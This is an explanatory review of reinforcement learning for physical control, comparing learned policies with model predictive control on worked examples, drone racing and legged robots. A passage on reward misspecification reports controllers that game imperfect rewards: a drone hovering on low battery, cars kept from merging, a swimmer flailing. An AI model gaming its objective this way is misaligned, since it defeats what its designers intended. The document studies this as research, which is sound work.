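# Performance-driven and safety-aware reinforcement learning for control

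## What does reinforcement learning optimise when it controls a machine?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. When the program controls a machine, the decisions are physical commands, such as the torque at a robot's joint or the power going to a cooling fan. The program tries a command, measures the machine's response and the resulting reward, and gradually shifts towards commands that produce more reward. Its main attraction is that it can do this without equations for the machine, since good equations are hard to obtain for many machines.

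Trial and error can damage a real machine, and a high total reward does not prove that the machine stayed within its limits. Performance-driven research evaluates a controller by its reward, while safety-aware research also requires it to keep the machine within limits, sometimes with a mathematical proof that it will. Both start from the same optimisation problem, which predates reinforcement learning.

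### The optimal control problem

At each time step the machine is in some state x, a list of numbers (positions, speeds, temperatures) that captures everything about its present condition that matters for its future. The controller chooses an input u, and the state changes to

x′ = f(x, u, w)

where x′ is the next state and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that nobody chooses. The function f is the dynamics. A policy π is the rule that picks the input from the state, so "policy" and "controller" mean the same thing here. Each step also earns a reward r(x, u). Control engineers more often speak of a cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed, and minimise it.

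The optimal control problem is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward:

J(π) = E[ r(x₀, u₀) + γ r(x₁, u₁) + γ² r(x₂, u₂) + … ]

The symbol E stands for the average over all the disturbances that might occur. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018), a survey for control engineers and machine-learning researchers, treats reinforcement learning as this problem with f unknown. Recht acknowledges that discounting is partly a mathematical convenience, since it makes an endless sum finite and the resulting equations simple.

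The standard mathematical form of the problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of inputs, the probability p(x′ | x, u) of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and input, however the machine got there. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) points out that specifying these probabilities is equivalent to writing x′ = f(x, u, w), because the dynamics f and the random disturbance w together determine them.

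*A Markovian Decision Process* (1957), by the mathematician Richard Bellman, gives an early example. A factory machine sometimes makes a defective item and sometimes breaks down, and its operator has to decide whether to keep producing, stop and inspect, or replace parts. The state is the number of items produced since each possible source of trouble was last checked, and the aim is to minimise the expected cost per item.

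Most everyday controllers, such as a thermostat or a cruise control, follow a reference that somebody has already chosen, and the engineer's main worry is stability. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, argued that for many tasks finding the reference is the hard part. Their example was a two-legged robot, whose designer may not know which path each limb should trace but can easily state the objective of moving forward, staying upright and not damaging the robot. Without a reference to follow, the reward has to specify the whole task.

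### Planning with a dynamics model

If f is known, the designer can compute a good policy before the machine moves. Trying every possible sequence of inputs is infeasible because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the task. Bellman (1954) observed in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* that a rule for choosing the current input from the current state is enough, so the whole sequence isn't needed. The designer can compute this rule using the principle of optimality, which requires that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions be optimal for the state it led to.

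Write V(x) for the largest expected reward obtainable from state x. The principle then gives the Bellman equation,

V(x) = max E[ r(x, u) + γ V(x′) ]

where the maximum runs over the inputs u. In words, the value of a state is the best available combination of reward now and value later. Dynamic programming solves this by working backwards. At the final step only the immediate reward counts, so the best input is easy to find; the values at that step then settle the best input one step earlier, and so on back to the start. The difficulty is the number of states. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 cells for two variables and a trillion for six.

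Model predictive control (MPC) plans as it runs instead of computing a policy for every state in advance. At every step, the controller uses the dynamics model to plan a short way ahead from the present state, applies the first input, measures the new state and plans again. Replanning corrects for disturbances and for moderate errors in the model. Because the plan stops early, the controller usually adds an estimate of the value of the final planned state. Recht notes that a longer plan makes this estimate matter less and the accuracy of the model matter more. MPC is closely related to reinforcement learning in this respect, and *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the Markov decision process at the centre of both.

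### Learning from trials alone

When f is unknown, an indirect method fits a dynamics model to data and then plans with it, while a direct method learns a policy from data without a model. The direct method is now called model-free reinforcement learning. Sutton and colleagues argued for it on computational grounds. Adaptive controllers of the time re-estimated the model and re-solved the control problem at each step. For simple linear tasks, they wrote, this takes little computation and the choice of method hardly matters, but for nonlinear optimal control it takes a great deal. They also described Dyna, which combines the two methods by training a learner on both real experience and imaginary experience from a model.

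Their main example of a direct method was Q-learning, which Watkins had introduced in a 1989 thesis. It replaces V(x) with a function of two arguments. Q(x, u) is the expected total reward for applying input u in state x and acting optimally from then on. This function has a Bellman equation of its own,

Q(x, u) = E[ r(x, u) + γ max Q(x′, u′) ]

with the maximum over the next input u′. The change looks small, but it removes the need for a model. With V alone, a controller must predict where each input leads before it can compare them. With Q it only has to look up which input has the highest number.

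The learner begins with a table of guesses for Q and repeats four steps:

1. Observe the state x and apply an input u, usually the one with the highest Q but now and then a random one.
2. Record the reward r and the next state x′.
3. Form the target r + γ max Q(x′, u′) from the present table.
4. Move the entry for (x, u) a fraction α of the way towards the target, and leave all other entries alone.

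No step uses f, because the machine itself supplies the next state, and many repetitions average out the disturbance. For a finite table, Watkins proved that the estimates converge to the true Q with probability one, provided that the learner keeps trying every input in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The first condition is a strong one for a machine, because it requires trying harmful inputs too.

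As in dynamic programming, the number of states also grows too quickly for a table, so practical systems represent Q with a neural network or another adjustable function, and the proof no longer applies. Continuous inputs also make it harder to choose an action. The deep Q-network, which used a neural network to learn Atari games, chose among 4 to 18 actions depending on the game. A motor accepts any torque in a range, so finding the best one means solving an optimisation problem at every step.

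Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has parameters θ, which may be the weights of a neural network or a single number, and it draws its inputs at random from a distribution π(u | x; θ). The question is how to change θ so that the average reward rises, when nobody knows how the machine turns inputs into states. Let τ be one complete run and R(τ) its total reward. A standard identity gives

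∇J = E[ R(τ) ∇ log p(τ; θ) ]

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to θ and p(τ; θ) is the probability of the run. That probability is a product of two sorts of factor, the policy's choices π(u | x; θ) and the machine's responses p(x′ | x, u). The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The machine's responses do not contain θ, so their gradient is zero and they drop out:

∇J = E[ R(τ) × sum over the run of ∇ log π(u | x; θ) ]

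The learner can compute all the remaining terms. The REINFORCE algorithm runs the policy, adds up the reward, and adjusts θ to make the inputs of well-rewarded runs more likely. Suppose the policy is u = −Kx + e, where e is random noise with variance σ² and the gain K is the only parameter. Each step then contributes −ex/σ² to the sum. If x is positive and the noise lowers the input, this term is positive, so a good reward for the run raises K.

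The estimate is unbiased but very noisy, because the same total R(τ) is used to judge every input in the run. It also depends on the reward's zero point, which is arbitrary. Recht points out that subtracting a million from rewards between 0 and 1 doesn't change the ranking of policies but slows the basic algorithm by a factor of a million.

Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by learning a value function alongside the policy. The theoretical support comes from Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, who proved that

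∇J = Σ d(x) Σ ∇π(u | x; θ) Q(x, u)

Here the first sum runs over states and the second over inputs, d(x) measures how often the policy visits state x, and Q is the value under the present policy. A change in θ also changes which states the machine visits, but the formula needs no term for this effect, which makes it usable with sampled data. The critic learns an estimate of Q from experience, and the actor, which is the policy, uses this estimate where REINFORCE uses the raw total. In practice the critic often supplies the advantage Q(x, u) − V(x), which measures how much better an input is than the policy's average in that state, and this solves the zero-point problem. Sutton and colleagues proved that a scheme of this type converges to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change of θ improves, as long as the critic has a form that matches the actor's.

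Two well-known algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), are actor-critic methods. Schoellig and colleagues consider actor-critic methods among the model-free methods best suited to control, but note that the methods require a lot of data and do not guarantee safety.

### One machine, solved twice

A machine with one state variable is enough to compare planning and learning in full. Let

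x′ = 1.2x + u, with cost x² + u² at each step and no discount.

Without control, the state grows by 20% per step. The cost function penalises both distance from zero and the control effort used to return there. This is a small case of the linear-quadratic regulator, the class of problems with linear dynamics and quadratic cost. Recht calls it the simplest non-trivial class in optimal control, and engineers can solve it exactly.

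With the model in hand, guess that the lowest total cost from x has the form Px². The Bellman equation, with cost in place of reward, becomes

Px² = min [ x² + u² + P(1.2x + u)² ]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −Kx with K = 1.2P / (1 + P). Putting this back in gives the Riccati equation for the problem,

P = 1 + 1.44P / (1 + P), or P² − 1.44P − 1 = 0

The roots are about 1.95 and −0.51. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so P ≈ 1.95 and K ≈ 0.79. Under this policy, each state is 1.2 − 0.79 ≈ 0.41 times the previous one, so a machine that starts at 1 moves to 0.41, 0.17 and 0.07. MPC gives nearly the same gain when it plans only a few steps ahead. If it adds x² for the final state to the sum it minimises, the gain is 0.60 with one step, 0.76 with two and 0.79 with three.

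The discount factor affects stability. With an extreme value of γ = 0.1, the same calculation gives a gain of only 0.12, and the state is multiplied by 1.08 at each step. The "optimal" policy lets the state grow for ever because future costs hardly count.

Now suppose that the learner does not know the 1.2. Steven Bradtke, then at the University of Massachusetts, showed how Q-learning can still find the gain, in *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Linear Quadratic Regulation*. In these problems Q is itself quadratic, so for the scalar machine it has just three unknown coefficients:

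Q(x, u) = ax² + 2bxu + cu²

The method starts from a policy that already keeps the machine stable, say u = −0.5x. It first estimates Q for that policy, meaning the cost of applying any input u once and following u = −0.5x afterwards. Write vx² for the cost of following the policy from the outset, so that v = a − b + 0.25c. Suppose the machine is at x = 1 on three occasions and the learner tries the inputs 0, −1 and 1. It measures next states of 1.2, 0.2 and 2.2 and costs of 1, 2 and 2. In each case Q must equal the cost just paid plus v times the square of the next state:

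a = 1 + 1.44v

a − 2b + c = 2 + 0.04v

a + 2b + c = 2 + 4.84v

The solution is a ≈ 4.53, b ≈ 2.94 and c ≈ 3.45. The input that minimises Q is u = −(b/c)x, so the improved gain is 0.85. The learner runs new trials with this gain and repeats the process.

| Round | Gain K | Factor 1.2 − K | Total cost from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.700 | 2.451 |
| 1 | 0.852 | 0.348 | 1.964 |
| 2 | 0.795 | 0.405 | 1.952 |
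| 3 | 0.794 | 0.406 | 1.952 |

After three rounds, the result matches the Riccati solution to three decimals. An engineer would read the 1.2 directly from the first trial, but the learner uses that measurement only to calculate a cost. The departures from u = −0.5x are essential because, if the learner had followed its policy exactly, the data would have determined only v, not the separate values of a, b and c, and the learner would have had no basis for improving its gain.

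Bradtke tested the method on a simulated flexible beam with 20 state variables and one control point. Q has 231 coefficients for this system, and the learner took 500 time steps per round. After eight rounds the gain was so close to the optimum that the computer's precision limited further improvement. Bradtke, Ydstie and Barto published the full proof of convergence in *Adaptive linear quadratic control using policy iteration* (1994) and described it as the first such result for a continuous problem. The proof requires that the inputs can steer every part of the state and that the exploration is varied enough. The theorem in Bradtke's earlier paper also requires a stabilising policy before learning starts, which for the scalar machine means a gain between 0.2 and 2.2.

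The more obvious approach, Watkins's original rule, estimates the optimal Q directly instead of improving one policy at a time. Bradtke showed that it can settle on the wrong solution. For x′ = x + u with γ = 0.9, the rule has two resting points, the optimal Q and one whose policy multiplies the state by about 2.7 at every step. In experiments, the algorithm settled at the second when its initial guesses were close enough to it. The machine with the factor of 1.2 has the same problem. The discarded root P ≈ −0.51 also satisfies the equation that Q-learning is meant to solve, and its policy multiplies the state by 2.46 at every step. An engineer rejects that root because a cost cannot be negative, but the update rule contains no such check.

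The successful method also relied on prior knowledge of the machine. It used the quadratic form of Q that follows from linear dynamics and quadratic cost, and the proof depends on that form being an exact match. Recht points out that "model-free" nearly always means without a model of the state transitions, and that choosing a form for Q is also a modelling assumption.

Both routes end at a gain of 0.79 because both minimise the same sum, which contains only x² and u². At x = 10 the policy commands an input of −7.9, whether or not the motor can deliver it. In linear-quadratic problems, zero-mean random disturbances raise the expected cost but don't change the best gain, however strong the noise is, so they don't make the policy more cautious. The averaging goes back to Bellman, who wrote in 1954 that with random outcomes it is "in general meaningless to speak of maximizing the return", and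 that some average has to be used instead. When the objective is an average, many good runs can offset a rare bad one.

A designer can write a limit into the reward. For a cart that balances a pole, Schoellig and colleagues include a factor in the reward that falls to zero as the cart nears the end of its track. This makes the end of the track less rewarding but does not forbid the cart from reaching it. Their general statement of the control problem keeps limits separate from the objective, as constraints that every state and input must satisfy. Standard reinforcement learning maximises an expected sum of rewards, without such constraints unless someone adds them.

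## How well does learning from reward alone perform?

Model-free reinforcement learning has produced policies that outrace world-champion drone pilots, and in less than 20 minutes it can train a four-legged robot to climb stairs. Both results used the actor-critic methods described above, with neural networks as the actor and the critic. Almost all the trial and error takes place in a simulator, where a crash damages nothing.

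The learning algorithm is "model-free" in that it doesn't use the equations of motion, but engineers still have to write those equations into the simulator. The policy then has to work on a real machine whose motion doesn't match them exactly. The approach therefore depends on simulated experience being easy to generate and on making the policy tolerant of the simulator's errors.

### Simulation at scale

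Most of the researchers below used proximal policy optimization (PPO). A plain policy-gradient step can change the policy so much that the data behind the step no longer describe it, and PPO limits this change. Write s for the new policy's probability of an input divided by the old policy's, and A for the advantage that the critic estimates. PPO maximises the average of

min[ sA, clip(s, 0.8, 1.2) A ]

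where the clip function keeps s between 0.8 and 1.2. If an input did better than average, A is positive, and making that input more likely improves the expression only until its probability has risen by 20%. After each round of updates PPO discards its data and collects more with the new policy, so it constantly needs fresh experience.

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) generated training experience by simulating 4,096 copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on one graphics processor. Earlier set-ups usually simulated robots on ordinary processors, and moving the data to the graphics processor that trained the network was a bottleneck. Each update used 24 time steps from every robot, or 98,304 samples, and training took 1,500 updates. At 50 time steps per second, the total is about 34 days of walking.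 Earlier policies that could sense the terrain had taken 82 to 120 hours to train.

Adding robots helps only up to a point. When each update uses a fixed amount of data, more robots means a shorter stretch of experience from each, and learning suffered when that stretch fell below about half a second. The order of tasks also mattered. The robots began on easy ground, and each one moved to harder terrain after crossing its 8-metre tile. The steps in the terrain grew from 5 to 20 cm. A robot that covered less than half of the commanded distance moved back a level.

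### Tolerating the simulator's errors

Domain randomisation prepares a policy for differences between the simulator and the machine. The engineer draws uncertain physical parameters, such as friction or drag, at random for each simulated run, and the learner looks for the policy with the best average over all the draws:

maximise E[ J(π; ξ) ]

where ξ is one draw of the parameters and J(π; ξ) is the expected total reward on the machine that has them.

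The scalar machine from the previous section, x′ = 1.2x + u, illustrates the effect. Its best gain was 0.79. If the factor 1.2 is uncertain by 50% either way, the true value lies between 0.6 and 1.8. At 1.8, a gain of 0.79 multiplies the state by 1.01 at every step, so the machine is unstable. If all values in the range are equally likely, the gain with the lowest average cost is about 1.0, which keeps the machine stable throughout the range. When the factor is 1.2, however, the cost is about 7% higher than with a gain of 0.79.

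Rudin and colleagues randomised the ground friction, added noise to the measurements and gave each robot a random push every ten seconds. They also used a neural network to model the motors, because ANYmal's springy actuators are hard to simulate. The simulated robots almost always climbed 20 cm steps, which are close to the limit of their legs' reach.

The real robot also walked up and down stairs. The policy's outputs went straight to the motors, with no filter or constraint check. The policy was less robust than in simulation because its terrain map contained errors. These caused trouble mainly at high speed, so the researchers capped the commanded speed at 0.6 m/s. They showed these trials in photographs and a video but gave no success rate. The reward had nine weighted terms, and some policies dragged a leg or carried the body too high or too low until the researchers adjusted the weights.

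### Racing against champions

Drone racing offers a clearer measure of performance because a system can be compared with expert pilots. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, built Swift, a system that flies a racing drone using only onboard sensors and computing. They rewarded the policy for moving towards the next gate, keeping that gate in the camera's view and giving smooth commands, and penalised it for crashing. They trained it with PPO on 100 simulated drones for 50 minutes. During training, the critic received the drone's exact position and velocity, which a drone in a race can only estimate. The critic can use these exact values because only the actor is needed in flight.

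The researchers corrected the simulator instead of randomising its dynamics. They flew an early policy for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position. They used these data to build two models, one of the errors in the drone's position estimates and one of the errors in its simulated accelerations, and continued training with both included. In simulated tests with realistic noise or aerodynamics, three alternatives failed to complete a lap: a policy without the corrections, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and an MPC that followed a precomputed trajectory. The MPC had been the fastest under ideal conditions. Part of Swift's advantage was access to real data, but when the researchers also gave the alternatives the noise model, Swift was still the only one to complete the track reliably.

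Swift raced three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash, but Swift had no information about its opponent and flew for the best expected time throughout.

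A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 tested learned policies under conditions outside the researchers' control. The organisers supplied the drones, allowed only one camera and no external tracking, and did not let the teams measure the track precisely. The winning system, which Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe in *MonoRace*, also beat three human world champions in knockout races. Its policy was a network with three layers of 64 neurons that sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. Its best time for two laps was 16.56 seconds, while the human pilots' recorded times in other heats ranged from 19.1 to 24.1 seconds. The official results include no finishing times for the three humans in their races against it, or for either drone in the final.

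The team trained several policies, mostly with physical parameters randomised by 40% or more, and found a clear trade-off between speed and reliability. The most reliable policy succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights but never finished in under 23 seconds. Simulation predicted finishing times well but was worse at predicting crashes, because it did not model the vision errors that caused some of them.

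In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained drones to race in groups. In 64,000 simulated races between four drones, policies trained alone for speed averaged the fastest laps, at 4.93 seconds, but failed to finish most races. When four copies of such a policy raced each other, they collided at the first gate 85% of the time. A policy trained against a varied pool of opponents lapped in 4.96 seconds and had the highest completion rate.

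That policy finished all five of its real one-against-one races with Marvin Schaepper, a Swiss champion who had also raced Swift. Schaepper, who never crashed when flying alone, completed 53% of the distance on average in these races. The policy became safer because of the opponents it trained against, without any hard constraint. But with eight simulated drones, twice as many as in training, average completion fell to 56%.

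### A better optimiser or a better objective?

Learning has beaten optimal control as well as human pilots. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero et al., 2023) compared PPO with two optimal-control methods on the same track. Trajectory tracking computes the fastest trajectory in advance, which takes hours, and then uses MPC to follow it. Contouring control also uses MPC, but it follows a path without a fixed timetable and balances making progress against staying close to the path. The researchers designed all three controllers with the same simple model of the drone, then tested them on that model, on a more realistic simulator and on a real drone. The table gives average lap times and the share of successful runs.

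| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Optimal control was faster on the model it was designed for, but fell behind when the drone differed from that model. A time-optimal trajectory uses all the available thrust, which leaves none for corrections. In earlier work, trajectory tracking succeeded in every run on a real drone, but only with a reduced maximum thrust and a lap time of 6.12 seconds.

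PPO had a different objective. If d is the distance to the next gate, the reward at each step was

d(before) − d(after) − 0.01 × (rotation rate)

with a penalty of 10 for a collision and a bonus of 10 for finishing. In a run of fixed length, a faster drone passes more gates and collects more reward. The expression contains no reference path. Song and colleagues could therefore see two possible explanations: PPO might be better at optimising, or it might be optimising something better.

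They tested the first explanation by training PPO on the tracking cost that MPC minimises. PPO had larger tracking errors than MPC on both simulated drones, so it was not the better optimiser. They then trained one PPO policy on the tracking cost and another on gate progress, both without domain randomisation. On the realistic simulator, the tracking policy failed, while the gate-progress policy passed every gate. Both used the same algorithm, so the objective must explain the difference. After a disturbance, a tracking policy heads back to its planned trajectory even if the drone can no longer follow it, whereas a policy trained on gate progress can take a new path from the drone's current position.

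Song and colleagues conclude that dividing the task into planning and tracking limits optimal control. This goes further than their experiments, which covered only two objectives for MPC. In *MPCC++*, Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024) found a better objective. They surrounded the reference path with a tunnel that is wide between gates and narrow at each gate, so the controller no longer had to stay close to the path. They also added an aerodynamic correction fitted to flight data and chose the controller's eight parameters with an automatic search based on simulated lap time.

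On the real drone, this controller averaged 5.38 seconds per lap and did not crash in ten runs of three laps. Krinner and colleagues compared this with the PPO results from the earlier study, which were 5.35 seconds per lap and an 85% success rate. The difference in success rates is weak evidence, since a policy that succeeds 85% of the time would complete all ten runs about one time in five. The lap times show that MPC can match reinforcement learning on this task. Song and colleagues were probably right that the objective made the difference, but MPC can have a good objective too. *Race to Recovery* (2026), a paper on safety systems for cars, still ranks reinforcement learning ahead of the best MPC for driving and flying at the limit of handling. That ranking looks too strong for a single drone on an empty track.

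The improved MPC borrowed from reinforcement learning, since it searched for parameters by trial and error with a reward. It also took more engineering. The solver had to finish its calculation in time, and the team had to compensate for delays. They replaced the tunnel's hard constraints with soft ones, because a small error near the edge could otherwise leave the solver without a solution.

### Predicting when learning will help

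Training an agent to find out whether it can beat MPC takes a lot of resources. In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) propose a screening test that needs only a model and some measured data to calculate two numbers, the knowledge advantage and the learnability.

The knowledge advantage measures how much the controller loses because its model is imperfect. The test finds a range of disturbances wide enough to account for all the measurements, draws disturbances from it and simulates two MPCs. The nominal MPC assumes that there are no disturbances, while the oracle MPC knows the whole sequence in advance. The knowledge advantage is

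κ = average of [ 1 − (oracle cost / nominal cost) ]

If κ is near 0, better knowledge would hardly help, and MPC is the recommended choice under the test. If κ is near 1, perfect knowledge would remove nearly all of the cost.

A high κ is not enough, since no learner can predict pure noise. Learnability measures whether the model's errors follow a pattern. For every time step, the test subtracts the model's prediction from the measured output and calculates a coefficient d, between 0 and 1, for how strongly this error depends on the preceding state and input. Chance alone makes d slightly positive. To correct for this, the test pairs the errors from one trajectory with the states and inputs from another, which breaks any real connection, and repeats this 999 times. If q is the value that these shuffled coefficients exceed only 5% of the time, the learnability is

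ρ = max[ 0, (d − q) / (1 − q) ]

Schulte and colleagues checked the test on five simulated problems. For each problem, they tuned an MPC and two learning algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC reuses old data and rewards some randomness in the policy. They trained each agent five times with different random seeds. Lower costs are better, and a dash means a low κ had already settled the question.

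| Problem | κ | ρ | MPC cost | PPO cost | SAC cost | Wins for the better agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, noisy velocity | 0.11 | – | 101.4 | 131.6 | 103.5 | 0 of 5 |
| Cart and pole, noise in all states | 0.88 | 0.00 | 88.0 | 251.3 | 93.3 | 0 of 5 |
| Cart and pole, unmodelled track force | 0.98 | 0.98 | 104.2 | diverged | 96.3 | 5 of 5 |
| Chemical reactor, wrong reaction rates | 0.003 | – | 1332.1 | 1345.5 | 1399.9 | 0 of 5 |
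| Quadrotor, unmodelled ground effect | 0.04 | – | 4.07 | 4.59 | diverged | 0 of 5 |

In four of the five problems, MPC beat the better learning algorithm in every seed. The margin ranged from 1% for the reactor to 13% for the quadrotor. The reactor model's rates were wrong by 5 to 10%, but the temperature and concentrations change slowly, so MPC has time to correct its plan. When noise affects all four states of the cart and pole, an oracle would do far better than the nominal MPC, but the noise has no pattern for a learner to find.

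The exception was a cart whose model left out the track's friction and slight unevenness. The missing force depends only on the cart's position and speed, so a learner can discover it. SAC reduced the cost by about 8%, with an improvement in all five seeds, while PPO diverged. The knowledge advantage was 0.98 here, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a given algorithm will succeed, as Schulte and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't predict the size of the gain, because the oracle has perfect information that no learner gets.

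The test took about nine minutes for the problem with noisy velocity, compared with more than three hours to tune and train SAC. The test is slow for larger systems, and finding the disturbance range took more than two hours for a system with ten outputs. The evidence for the test is also limited, since it includes only one problem in which learning performed better. In that problem, learning was compared with an MPC that ignored the missing force. An engineer could instead fit the force to data and add it to the model, as Krinner and colleagues did with aerodynamics. The experiment shows that learning the force helps, but not whether model-free learning is the best way to learn it.

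The test would also miss the kind of advantage that Song and colleagues found, because it compares two MPCs on the same cost and so cannot detect the benefit of an objective that only reinforcement learning can optimise. Model-free learning can thus improve performance when the real goal is hard to express in a form that MPC can solve in time, or when the model's errors have a pattern that matters for the task. In either case, the comparison depends on how much effort goes into the MPC. MPC does as well or better, without hours of training, if the errors are random, or if the model is adequate and the cost is standard, as in the linear-quadratic example.

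A learned policy can still be the better choice when it performs only as well as MPC, because it can need less computing power. Krinner and colleagues ran their MPC 100 times a second on a desktop computer, while the policy that won in Abu Dhabi ran 500 times a second on the drone's own flight controller.

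## Why did researchers come to doubt that reward alone is enough?

The racing drones and walking robots of the previous section learned in good simulators, on tasks with an obvious measure of success, but many machines have neither. Even with both, a learner has to make mistakes before it can avoid them, its reward may leave out something that matters, and a high score does not prove that the machine is stable.

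### Mistakes during learning

A learner discovers that an input is harmful by applying it, which is risky when it starts with no knowledge. In the scalar machine from the first section, x′ = 1.2x + u, the state grows about 95-fold in 25 steps if the untrained policy applies no input. Deliberate exploration adds more mistakes. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the learner picks a random input with probability ε and its preferred input otherwise. With ε fixed at 0.05 and 50 decisions a second, it applies an average of 2.5 random inputs a second, however good its policy has become.

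In *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026) trained each of four algorithms five times on a simulated underwater vehicle and counted the training episodes in which the vehicle's response became unstable. The average was about 106 for deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), 108 for its successor TD3, 1,096 for PPO and 3,972 for TD-MPC2, which learns a dynamics model and plans with it. A simulator can be restarted after each failure, but the first failure on a real vehicle could end the experiment.

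Exploration can also lead a policy to learn the wrong behavior. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained DDPG on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot so unstable that exploration noise can cause sudden falls. The policy learned only to collect a survival bonus by staying upright until the run ended after 1,000 steps.

### What the reward leaves out

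Suppose a cautious policy earns 100 on every run, while a risky one earns 110 on 99 runs out of 100 and crashes on the other. If a crash scores −500, the risky policy averages 103.9, so maximizing average reward favors it. Only a crash penalty above 890 would reverse the choice. If the risky policy crashes once in 10,000 runs, the penalty has to exceed 99,890. The designer therefore has to guess the penalty before training, without knowing how often the trained policy will crash.

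An enormous penalty is a poor default because large, rare rewards make gradient-based learning inefficient. Henderson and colleagues found that the scale of the reward matters even when it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In one test, they multiplied every reward by a constant, and DDPG failed to learn when the constant was below 0.01. Control engineers also have to choose weights, and Recht calls the design of cost functions something of an art form. But an engineer using MPC can at least state a limit as a constraint instead of penalizing violations.

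A reward can also have the wrong terms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that earns reward for serving users on the ground, and hovers near them while its battery runs dangerously low. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) defines a reward as hackable if optimising it can reduce the true reward, which captures what the designer wants.

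In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan and colleagues (2022) trained agents on deliberately imperfect rewards in four environments, including traffic control and blood glucose management. Reward hacking occurred in five of their nine settings. More capable agents often earned more of the imperfect reward and less of the true one. In a simulated motorway merge, policies with small networks let the controlled car join the traffic, but those with larger networks stopped it from merging. A merging car slows the traffic it joins, so a reward for average speed can favour a car that never merges. Some of these changes in behaviour came abruptly as agents became more capable, so tests of a weaker agent would have given little warning.

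Even a reward that appears to rise as intended can be misleading. Henderson and colleagues found that a simulated swimmer could earn a reward of about 130 by curling up and flailing, more than the 107 that PPO averaged on the task. The problem was visible in video replays but not in the learning curves, which looked like successful training.

### The same algorithm, different results

Henderson and colleagues also trained one algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, ten times to make a simulated two-legged "cheetah" run. They changed only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. They then split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), even though the groups differed only in their seeds. A comparison of two different algorithms on five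 runs each could likewise make one look better by chance.

The code also affected the scores. Three published versions of TRPO, run with the same settings on the same task, scored 1,939, 834 and 205. On Hopper, PPO's score fell from 2,790 to 61 when the researchers gave the policy a larger network and kept the other settings the same.

Later work confirmed that such details matter. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) reports more than 250,000 experiments in five continuous-control environments. Even the distribution of the untrained policy's first actions had a large effect. For *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025), Hundal, Xiao and colleagues ran five versions of PPO on 56 Atari games. Three versions beat human performance in half of their trials, and the other two did so in less than 15%. When the researchers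 repeated an earlier study with a different version of DDPG, two of the three outcomes they tested reversed.

Once training ends, engineers can freeze the network and test it, so this variation does not make a finished policy unpredictable. But if they retrain the network, the new policy may behave differently and the old test results no longer apply. The variation also makes published rankings of algorithms less reliable, including rankings of safety methods.

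### Recht's linear-quadratic test

Nobody knows the best possible score for a simulated cheetah. Recht's 2018 survey instead compared methods on linear-quadratic problems, where the optimum is known. The learner had to find a good controller from as few simulated runs as possible, without knowing the dynamics. Recht compared five methods:

- Nominal control fits a linear model to the data and designs a controller as if the model were exact.
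- Robust control fits the same model, estimates how wrong it might be and designs for the worst case within that error.
- Least-squares policy iteration (LSPI) estimates Q for the current policy and then improves the policy, much like Bradtke's method.
- Random search changes the controller's gains at random and moves them in directions that reduce the cost.
- Policy gradient randomises the inputs and uses the REINFORCE estimate.

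In the first problem, the controller pushed a mass along a line to a target. Nominal control and LSPI were nearly optimal after one run of ten steps. Policy gradient needed thousands of times as much data, and Recht could not get it to converge without two extra techniques.

The second problem was an idealised data centre with three heat sources. Without cooling, each source's temperature variable grows at each step by 1% of its own value plus 1% of each neighbour's. The objective penalises cooling heavily, so the best controller uses little of it. A small error in the model can make an unstable source look stable, and the controller then cools it too little. Nominal control often failed to stabilise the true system for this reason, while robust control was much more reliable. The model-free methods were far worse than both, even with ten times as much data. LSPI, which had done well on the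 first problem, did worse than random search.

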